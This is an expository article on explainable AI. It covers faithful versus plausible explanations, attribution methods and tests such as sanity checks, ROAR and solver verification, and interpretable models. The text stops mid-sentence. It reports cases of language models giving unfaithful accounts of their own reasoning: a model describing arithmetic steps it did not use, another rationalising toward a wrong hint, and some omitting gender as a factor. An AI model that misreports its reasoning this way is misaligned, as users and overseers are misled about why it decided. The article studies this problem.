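# Detecting wrong explanations from AI systems, and building explanations into models instead

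## What makes an explanation of an AI system wrong

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan, why an image classifier labelled a photograph "husky", or why a chatbot gave one answer and not another. MYCIN, a medical program, could already do this in the 1970s by listing the hand-written rules that had led it to a diagnosis. Most current systems are neural networks, which have no such rules to list. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the training data, and nobody decides what any one of those numbers stands for. Explaining an output therefore takes extra work, and that work can go wrong. From here on, "explanation" means any account of why a model produced a given output.

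### Forms of explanation

Feature attribution is a very common form of explanation. It gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a box on an application form) a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores make a heatmap. There are many ways to compute the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that delete or mask one word at a time and record how much the output changes, methods that compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, and methods that fit a small, readable model to imitate the big one near a single input.

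Other explanations are written in sentences. A fact-checking model might return "false" with a paragraph on which evidence contradicts the claim. Language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People read that as an explanation too, although Sun notes that researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers.

Some models compute with named concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone", and the explanation lists how much each concept added to the output. Other explanations are claims about a network's internals, specifically its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For example, in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activations that represented Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When they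 swapped in the activations for California, the answer became Sacramento.

Researchers have long disagreed about where explanations should come from. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One works on post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a model has been trained without any plan for explaining it. The other works on built-in explanations, which come from parts of the model that were designed to explain it and that also help compute the output. A small decision tree is the simplest example, since the path through the tree is both the computation and the explanation. A more ambitious one is the concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts through which the model's prediction must pass. Explanations of the same form can belong to either camp. The weights in a simple scoring formula and a heatmap for an ordinary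 image classifier are both feature attributions, but the weights are built in and the heatmap is post-hoc.

### Right, plausible, faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what in the model's computation led to the output. This is easy to confuse with whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, or whether the answer is right. You can judge plausibility by asking readers and correctness by checking the answer against the world, but only faithfulness is about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness because they kept finding researchers who confused the two.

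Correctness of the answer, plausibility of the explanation and faithfulness of the explanation can occur in any combination. Right answers can come with all four kinds of explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly worked out the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was plausible and also faithful, since Anthropic found the step it relied on, the square root of 64, in the activations. The model also correctly added 36 and 59, but when the researchers asked how, it gave a plausible and unfaithful explanation. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, whereas inside the model one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The researchers' own account of the sum is faithful, as far as they can tell with their tools, but implausible to anyone who learnt to carry the one. An explanation can also be neither plausible nor faithful,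 as a variation on an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. The highlights would help people judge the answers, but they have nothing to do with how the system decides. If the two rules were swapped, right answers would come with highlighted punctuation, which would be neither a plausible nor a faithful explanation.

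Explanations of wrong answers can be sorted in the same way. In the original version of that imaginary system, the explanation for a wrong answer cites punctuation, which is implausible and unfaithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a hard calculation and an incorrect hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote out steps that would lead to it, which is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Madsen and colleagues recount the case of a hiring system that rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing. "No mention of floor-buffing" is a faithful explanation of a bad rejection, but an implausible one, because most people would at first think it can't be the reason. Finally, an explanation of a mistake can be both faithful and plausible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model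 with three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and number of past crimes. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system. The three rules are the whole computation, so quoting them is always faithful, even though some of the predictions are wrong.

Neither a correct answer nor a convinced reader is good evidence that an explanation is faithful. The problem is worse with language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) points out that these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then from human feedback. Both teach the models to produce text that sounds like good reasoning, but do little to make it accurate about the models' own computation.

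### Ways of being unfaithful

An explanation can name a factor that had no influence on the model's decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision where the explanation cites "employment stability" but the model doesn't use it.

An explanation can also omit a factor that influenced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, with a line about each person's character and skills. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. The much newer GPT-5.2 has shown the same problem. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*,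 Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave it a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight, saying that it doesn't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

An explanation can also name the right factors but misdescribe how the model combined them. This happens when a model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one but actually used a different method. Heatmaps have a milder form of this problem, because they can correctly show which pixels mattered but leave out what the network did with them. Rudin prints two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

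Matton and colleagues measure the first two failures with a single score. For each factor in a question, they estimate how far the distribution of answers shifts when that factor alone changes, and how often the explanations cite it. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two estimates across all the factors in the question. A value near 1 means that the explanations cite the influential factors and omit the others. The measure would miss the false claim about carrying the one, because both of the numbers being added influence the answer and the explanation mentions both.

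### A lender's letter

Suppose a lender's model gives 1 point for a high income and 3 points for a favoured postcode, and approves applicants with 3 points or more. The score is $s = i + 3p$, where $i$ is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is 1 for the favoured postcode and 0 otherwise. There are only four kinds of applicant.

| High income | Favoured postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
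| no | no | 0 | refuse |
| yes | no | 1 | refuse |
| no | yes | 3 | approve |
| yes | yes | 4 | approve |

Suppose someone with neither a high income nor a favoured postcode applies for a loan. The model refuses, and the lender's letter gives a plausible reason, "income too low". If the applicant's income is raised and the postcode stays the same, the score is 1 and the model still refuses. If the postcode is changed instead, the score is 3 and the model approves. Each of these tests is an intervention, a deliberate change to the input, the written reasoning or the model's internals to see what happens to the output. Together they show that the letter cites income, which had no influence on the refusal, and omits the postcode, which did.

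Income doesn't change the decision for anyone in this table, so "income too low" is a false explanation of the decision. Income does change the score, so a letter that listed 1 point for income and 3 for postcode would be a faithful account of the scoring. Whether an explanation is correct therefore depends on which output it is supposed to explain, and people often leave that vague.

A lender could send this letter without lying. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy". A low income may be an excellent reason to doubt that someone will repay, even if it isn't the reason this model denied them credit. The mistake can also be statistical. If well-paid applicants mostly live in the favoured postcode, then "approve the well-paid" reproduces most of the model's decisions, and a post-hoc method that looks for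 a simple rule to match the outputs may well find that rule. Rudin thinks this is roughly what happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, saw that the simple model used race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a cleaner example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model to predict death within five years from four facts about a person. One standard way of computing feature attributions assigned importance to body mass index, which the model had never received, because it correlates with those four facts.

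### When the test is hard to read

Now make the correlation total. Suppose the model learnt its scores from past cases, and no high-income applicant from the other postcode ever appeared among them. The second row of the table is empty in training. The data then pin down the score in three rows and leave the fourth open. Take any formula of the form

$$s = 3p + a\,i + (1-a)\,i\,p.$$

For any number $a$, this formula gives 0, 3 and 4 in the three familiar rows and $a$ in the row nobody saw. When $a = 1$, it is the original formula, and raising the refused applicant's income doesn't change the decision. When $a = 3$, raising it reverses the decision, so "income too low" passes the test. Two lenders could therefore train models on the same cases, agree on every applicant either had seen, and still get opposite results when they test the explanation in the same letter.

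The applicant with the raised income is an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that, for a given trained model, the changed input caused the changed output. But they point out that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learnt to weigh evidence, and on inputs like this one the output depends heavily on unrelated factors, such as the random numbers the network started from. The explanation is still enough for an applicant who only wants to know what would have got the loan, because this is the model the bank runs. It doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what the model learnt from its data, since the next training run may end with a different $a$.

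This problem affects only half of the test. Changing the postcode moves the applicant into a row with many past cases, so the letter's failure to mention the postcode is still a clear omission.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes both requirements in its definition of faithfulness. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds models to satisfy that definition. First, the explanation must predict the effect of an intervention to within some tolerance $\xi$, so that $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the model's output score and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change the explanation implies. Second, training must have prepared the model for the kind of input the intervention creates. Otherwise the model is extrapolating, and a match or mismatch means little. The letter in the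 first version of the loan example fails the prediction requirement, while the income test in the second version fails the training requirement, whether or not the prediction matches.

Off-distribution inputs are hard to avoid with text. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and filling the gaps with words from other documents preserves the length but can introduce hints about the answer. *ICE* (2026), a method for testing explanations of language models, assumes that every intervention creates inputs the model did not train on, so it uses several kinds of intervention, each with its own distortions. That assumption is too strong for tables of records, where Mayne and colleagues can pick a second real patient or employee who differs from the original in one or two entries.

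### No answer key

Anyone can check the lender's letter because they can read the rule. For a real model, the true explanation is normally unavailable. This is partly because companies keep many models private, but mostly because the full computation is too complex to follow. A developer can inspect every multiplication a network performs and still have nothing a person could understand, and any explanation short enough to follow leaves something out. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black-box model everywhere, it could replace the model.

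People can't use their own judgment to determine which explanations are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. When annotators mark the words that ought to matter, they record how they themselves would decide, so agreement with their marks measures only how plausible an explanation is. Examining the model's internal computation gets closer to a correct explanation, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of that computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of some tens of words.

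That leaves indirect evidence, much of it from interventions. One counterexample can refute an explanation, but confirming it means checking case after case. The loan model has only four kinds of applicant, whereas COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and if each were a yes or no there would be over $10^{39}$ kinds. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree, so a method might be faithful enough for one task or range of inputs but not another. They also wanted built-in explanations to face the same tests as post-hoc ones, because a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing.

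Researchers disagree about what to do about wrong explanations. Some would keep explaining finished models and use tests to reject the false explanations. Others, including Rudin and Guide Labs, want the explanation built into the model, so that it is part of the computation it describes. A newer view is that language models can learn to describe themselves accurately. Still others would stop relying on explanations and test the decisions directly for accuracy and bias, on as many cases as they can get.

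## The case for explaining a trained model and testing the explanation

Supporters of explaining trained models point to the models already in use. Banks, hospitals and software companies run networks that nobody designed to be interpretable, and their decisions affect people now, whether or not someone later builds an interpretable replacement. Supporters treat a post-hoc explanation as a hypothesis that anyone who can run the model can test. For example, if a heatmap marks a dog's ears as the reason for the label "husky", hiding the ears should change the output more than hiding the grass does. On this view, a false explanation is an ordinary scientific error that experiments can catch, and researchers can drop a method that produces too many of them.

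For years researchers mostly skipped the experiments. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how the inventors of successive heatmap methods judged their results by eye, because they had no true explanations to compare them with. They counted a cleaner picture as an improvement. From 2018 on, researchers devised tests that don't rely on visual judgment, and several popular methods failed them.

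### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest feature attribution for a network is the gradient. For each input feature $x_j$, such as a pixel, the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the output $S$ changes when that feature changes slightly. For the lender's score, $s = i + 3p$, the gradients are 1 for income and 3 for postcode, which are exactly their weights in the formula. Gradients are less reliable for networks, because they differ from input to input and can be close to zero where a feature matters most. Once the score for "husky" has levelled off near its maximum, dimming the ears slightly does not change it, although removing them might.

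Integrated gradients get around this by moving in small steps from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input $x$, and adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The refused applicant has neither a high income nor the favoured postcode. If the baseline is an applicant with both, income gets −1 and postcode gets −3, which add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. If the baseline is another refused applicant with neither, both attributions are zero.

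Several other methods adjust the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image. Guided Backprop throws away negative values as it traces the output back through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer to produce a coarse map, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backprop.

LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In an example from *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019), the formula for credit-card customers who were late with their latest payment had an $R^2$ of 0.73, so it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the model's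 predictions for them.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. A feature's share is its average effect on the output when the features become known one at a time, taken over every possible order:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(T)$ is the model's average output when the features in $T$ have the applicant's values and the other features take values from other applicants. Suppose the lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common, and an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The averages for the refused applicant are as follows.

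| Known so far | Average score | Average decision |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0.5 |
| income not high | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| not in the favoured postcode | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Two features can become known in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half. For the score, income's share is $\tfrac12[(1.5-2)+(0-0.5)] = -0.5$, and the postcode's is $\tfrac12[(0.5-2)+(0-1.5)] = -1.5$. Together they account for the drop from the average score of 2 to this applicant's 0. For the decision, income's share is 0 and the postcode's is −0.5, so SHAP would have shown that the lender's letter was wrong to give income as the reason.

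That result depends on how the method fills in the missing values. Suppose half the applicants have a high income and live in the favoured postcode, and the other half have neither. One version of SHAP takes this correlation into account, so a low income also reveals the postcode. The average decision then falls from 0.5 to 0 once either feature is known, and each feature gets −0.25, even though the model ignores income. The interventional version fills in each value without regard to the correlation, and still gives income 0. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that people mainly use the interventional version because it is much easier to estimate. But it runs the model on off-distribution inputs, such as a high earner outside the favoured postcode, whom this population doesn't contain.

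### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model ought to depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until all the weights were random, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learnt no real connection between images and labels, so it can only guess the label of a new image. If the heatmap looks much the same after either change, it can't be explaining what the original network learnt.

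The researchers tried this on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on small networks trained on images of digits and clothes. Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture and involves no training. This may be why they had looked convincing, since readers expect the evidence for "bird" to be along the bird's outline.

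With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the network, but the signs were wrong, so evidence for "bird" was jumbled with evidence against it. When they took the signs into account, the rank correlation with the original heatmap dropped to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. They concluded that the bird stayed visible because the formula multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the image appears in the heatmap whatever the weights are.

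Passing this test does not show that a heatmap is correct, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still be wrong about what they do. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, that whether a heatmap passed depended more on the model than on the heatmap method. Still, the test is enough to rule out Guided Backprop for debugging a classifier like Inception v3.

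### Removing what the heatmap marks

A more direct approach is to delete the pixels with the highest scores, run the model again and see how far its accuracy falls. The better the heatmap, the faster accuracy should fall. But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike the images the model was trained on, so accuracy may fall because the picture is strange, regardless of what information was deleted.

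Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how serious this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The damaged images still held enough information to classify most of them, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from not having been trained on images like these.

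Their solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels it ranked highest with the average colour, and trained five new networks on the result. If the heatmaps picked out the pixels that matter, the new networks should do badly. For comparison, they also removed random pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model. In all, they made 540 altered datasets from photographs of everyday objects, birds and food.

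They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put all the useless features at the top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady, as it should, until all twelve useless features were gone.

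On the photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random choice in every collection and at every level of removal. Removing the pixels they marked lowered the new networks' accuracy less than removing pixels picked at random. SmoothGrad was no better than random, even though it averaged 15 heatmaps per image. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy heatmaps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain the improvement, though they noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

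Gradients had passed the scrambling tests, so a method can depend on the model and still point to pixels that a classifier doesn't need. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found similar results for integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP (a form of SHAP for neural networks). When any of these methods chose which pixels to remove, the retrained classifier kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM did well, although *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR favours blurry heatmaps.

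Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining, which is that the network being tested is no longer the one whose decisions needed explaining. Suppose everyone in a lender's data has either both a high income and the favoured postcode or neither. A model retrained without the postcode would use income instead and lose no accuracy, so the postcode would look unimportant even though the original model decided every case by it. Hooker and colleagues say they remove pixels in stages for this reason, because accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy of the redundant information is removed.

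### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a model whose reasons they already know and check whether an explanation identifies them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier they trained on these images told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learnt the backgrounds. A correct heatmap should therefore mark the background and leave the animal blank.

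Adebayo and colleagues scored 15 methods, including LIME and SHAP, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated images score near 0. They first compared each method with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the winners under ROAR, scored 0.06 and 0.08. They then adjusted the ideal map for each method, according to how that method scored the background alone. Every method now scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad came first with 0.98. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad most likely scored low at first because they concentrate on a few spots, whereas the first ideal map spread its weight over the whole background.

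The heatmaps revealed the planted shortcut, but they were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers gave 10% of the images the wrong label, then compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with the one for the same image from a network that had learnt the correct label. The two heatmaps were very similar for all the methods, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99.

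People didn't make good use of the heatmaps either. In one experiment, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Their median rating for the model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the heatmap method. Most noticed that the heatmap hadn't marked what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

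The researchers in the bird experiment knew what they were looking for, but a real user often doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) that identified one of the age groups. The heatmaps marked the tag or the stripes in images that contained them, but didn't reliably reveal the blur even in images that had it. When the images didn't contain the shortcut, as when a user doesn't know it exists, the heatmaps didn't reliably show that the network relied on it. They also gave false alarms, tending to mark the tag even for networks that ignored it.

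The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend various models. When participants didn't know what shortcut to look for, no group conclusively rejected the faulty models with any of the methods. Among those who did know, only the users of TCAV rejected them. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user names, so the user must already suspect something. A post-hoc explanation can help someone confirm a visible shortcut they already suspect, but these experiments suggest it is unlikely to reveal one that nobody has thought of.

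### Proving that an explanation is sufficient

Every test so far uses a sample of inputs, but for some models a computer can check an explanation against all possible inputs. This works best when the explanation is a rule. Anchors, a method by LIME's inventors, produces rules such as "if the income is low, refuse". A rule is sufficient if its conditions guarantee the output whatever the values of the other features.

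*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tests sufficiency with a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of constraints or proves that there are none. The constraints encode the model, the conditions in the explanation, and the requirement that the model give a different output. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the explanation is sufficient. For the lender's rule and the explanation "income too low", the solver would find the low earner in the favoured postcode, whom the model approves. The explanation "not in the favoured postcode" is sufficient because it has no counterexample.

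Their simplest example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes by asking one yes-or-no question per class. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains that this is because the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad has none of these either, yet the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver repairs the explanation by finding six conditions that do guarantee "reptile", including having a tail, which the toad lacks.

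The solver can also write an explanation from scratch. It starts with every feature of an animal that the model uses and tries dropping them one at a time, keeping a feature only if a counterexample appears without it. For a bear, it can drop "no feathers", because producing milk adds more to the mammal score than feathers could add to the bird score. It has to keep "milk", because the model would classify a feathered animal without milk as a bird. It can drop everything else, so the explanation is "milk". *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out, however, that a single input can have several minimal explanations, each sufficient by itself.

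Ignatiev and colleagues next trained larger models on five real datasets. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores from many small decision trees. The researchers used LIME or Anchors to explain the prediction for every distinct record, then used the solver to look for a counterexample to each explanation. The table gives the share of explanations that had one.

| What the model predicts | LIME | Anchors |
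|---|---|---|
| income above $50,000 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| whether a loan will go bad | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| reoffending after release from prison | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| reoffending, from the COMPAS data | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| credit risk, from German data | 85.3% | 99.7% |

These figures are partly the result of a strict standard. LIME produces weights, so the researchers had to turn its top features into a rule before they could check it. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of Anchors, requires only that a rule hold for a high proportion of inputs drawn from some chosen distribution, so a few counterexamples are to be expected. The solver may also find a counterexample that would never occur in real life, such as a combination of age and job that nobody has. But *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes the inventors of Anchors as describing a rule under which changes to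 the other features "do not matter", which is a claim about sufficiency that is fair to check. The same paper cites an experiment that counted the exceptions and found a significant chance of a wrong prediction.

The lengths of the explanations suggest that Anchors makes errors when its explanations are too short. For the loans, a sufficient explanation needed 1.4 features on average and Anchors gave 1.3, so it was nearly always right. For German credit risk, even the shortest sufficient explanations averaged 6.3 features, while Anchors gave 2.2. Short rules are easier to read, but they will often be false when the model uses many features. Longer ones also take more work to find. The solver needed about a second to check a typical explanation for German credit risk, and about a minute to find the shortest correct one.

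Sampling-based explanations of neural networks fail at similar rates. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and a similar method, SIS, were sufficient. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), which covers models that predict how a company's procedures will unfold, found that on every benchmark, under 20% of the explanations from Anchors were sufficient.

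Size is the main obstacle to using proof more widely. Dropping one pixel at a time from an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 50,000 proofs, each covering every possible brightness of the pixels already dropped. Researchers have made this faster. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) produces formal explanations for image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of neurons, provided the classifiers have a simple design and were specially trained to be easier to verify. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use approximate bounds to rule out irrelevant features, though the explanation may then be longer than necessary. Another approach is to choose a model that is easier to prove things about. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) needs far fewer proofs because it explains models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for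 each feature. But as of November 2026 nobody could produce formal explanations for the most capable networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), which extends the work to models whose features interact, acknowledges that verification programs still don't scale to networks of that kind.

### Running the model before accepting the explanation

A proof covers all inputs but works only on fairly small models. Running a model on one changed input works at any size, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring this test before an explanation is accepted. Its system, FAX, uses a language model to explain another model's decisions. The language model first calls tools such as SHAP and drafts an explanation in ordinary sentences. It then splits the draft into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans a change to the input that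 should alter the decision, or leave it unchanged, if the claim is true. FAX runs the explained model on the changed input. The final explanation keeps the claims that pass, drops or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges those that the test couldn't settle.

The researchers tested FAX on three programs that play Crafter, a game of gathering resources, making tools and dealing with monsters. A draft explanation might be that a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. The researchers had trained one program to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain a particular program's moves.

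To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model read it and write five predictions about what the program would do in altered scenes, then ran the program to check them. Over 41 questions, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best rival. Without the tests, FAX's score fell to 17%. It was 18% when the language model that wrote the explanation reflected on its draft and revised it without running anything. All the versions that used a language model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, so a reader could not have used fluency to tell which explanations were more accurate.

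The comparison tests each explanation on its own claims, so one that makes only simple claims may get easier tests. It also didn't include a rival given the same number of extra runs of the program without aiming them at particular claims, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the extra information alone. There was no such gain on three standard tables of medical, credit and criminal records. FAX scored 0.70 there, on a scale where random explanations get about 0.5, while a language model with no access to the explained model scored 0.74. It could apparently guess from general knowledge what a model would make of someone's blood sugar or criminal record. Checking the claims also uses about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text that the language model reads or writes) per question, compared with 14,900 without checking.

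An explanation leaves out a lot even when every claim in it has passed testing. Kim and colleagues point out that a change that reverses a decision may not be its only cause and doesn't establish a general rule. It also reveals little about how the model reached the decision. Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant, "We would have approved you if you had lived in the favoured postcode." The sentence is true and more useful than "income too low", but it doesn't include the fact that a high income adds a point to the score, or explain why the postcode should count for three.

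## The case for building the explanation into the model

The lender could have avoided all this testing by publishing its formula, which gives one point for a high income and three for the favoured postcode, and approves anyone with at least three points. The formula accounts for every decision, and no experiment could show that it misdescribes the scoring, because the lender uses that same formula to score applicants. Supporters of built-in explanations want to use models like this wherever possible. Where a task needs a large neural network, they want to design at least one part of the network so that people can read it.

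### Two arguments against explaining afterwards

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation could replace the model, so if people still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and someone who sees only their own explanation can't tell whether it is wrong. Rudin concludes that they can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the model either.

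A lender could partly answer this by running both models on the applicant's details and checking whether the outputs match. But matching outputs don't show that the models used the same facts. For example, a simple imitation of COMPAS used race, but that doesn't show that COMPAS did. Rudin would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

The argument is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. "You would have got the loan in the other postcode" can be exactly true without replacing the formula. Rudin replies that people often have to combine a prediction with facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS, for example, leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and some may not know that it is missing. They could see that it was missing from a published formula, but not from a list of changes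 that would reverse the prediction.

Rudin also objects to complexity itself. If people mistype 1% of the 130 or more entries that COMPAS needs, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. For a model that needs only age, sex and number of past crimes, the figure is 3%.

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs added a newer argument about training. Ordinary training rewards a network only for good predictions. It doesn't reward activations that divide into meaningful units, sensible responses when a word is missing, or written reasoning that matches the computation, yet every post-hoc method needs one of these. For example, a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, might detect gender perfectly in a network that never uses that information.

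Guide Labs accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but point out that nothing in training ensures it. Networks sometimes develop readable structure without being trained to, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it represented Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Guide Labs also worry about models that make the same predictions for different reasons, like the two lenders' formulas, which differed only in the row nobody had seen. They propose fixing the list of concepts, and what counts as a missing input, before training starts. Explanations from different training runs will then use the same terms, although two runs could still give the same concept different weights.

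### Models that people can read in full

A scoring system is a short list of facts with points attached. Doctors and criminologists have drawn them up by hand for decades, but an algorithm can also find one from data. Rudin gives an example, produced by an algorithm called RiskSLIM, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It gives 1 point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, 1 for an arrest under a local ordinance, 1 for being 18 to 24 on release, and −1 for being 40 or over. A score of $s$ corresponds to a risk of $1/(1+e^{1-s})$. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, a risk of 73.1%. A 41-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9%.

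RiskSLIM chooses the points $b_1, \dots, b_p$ by solving

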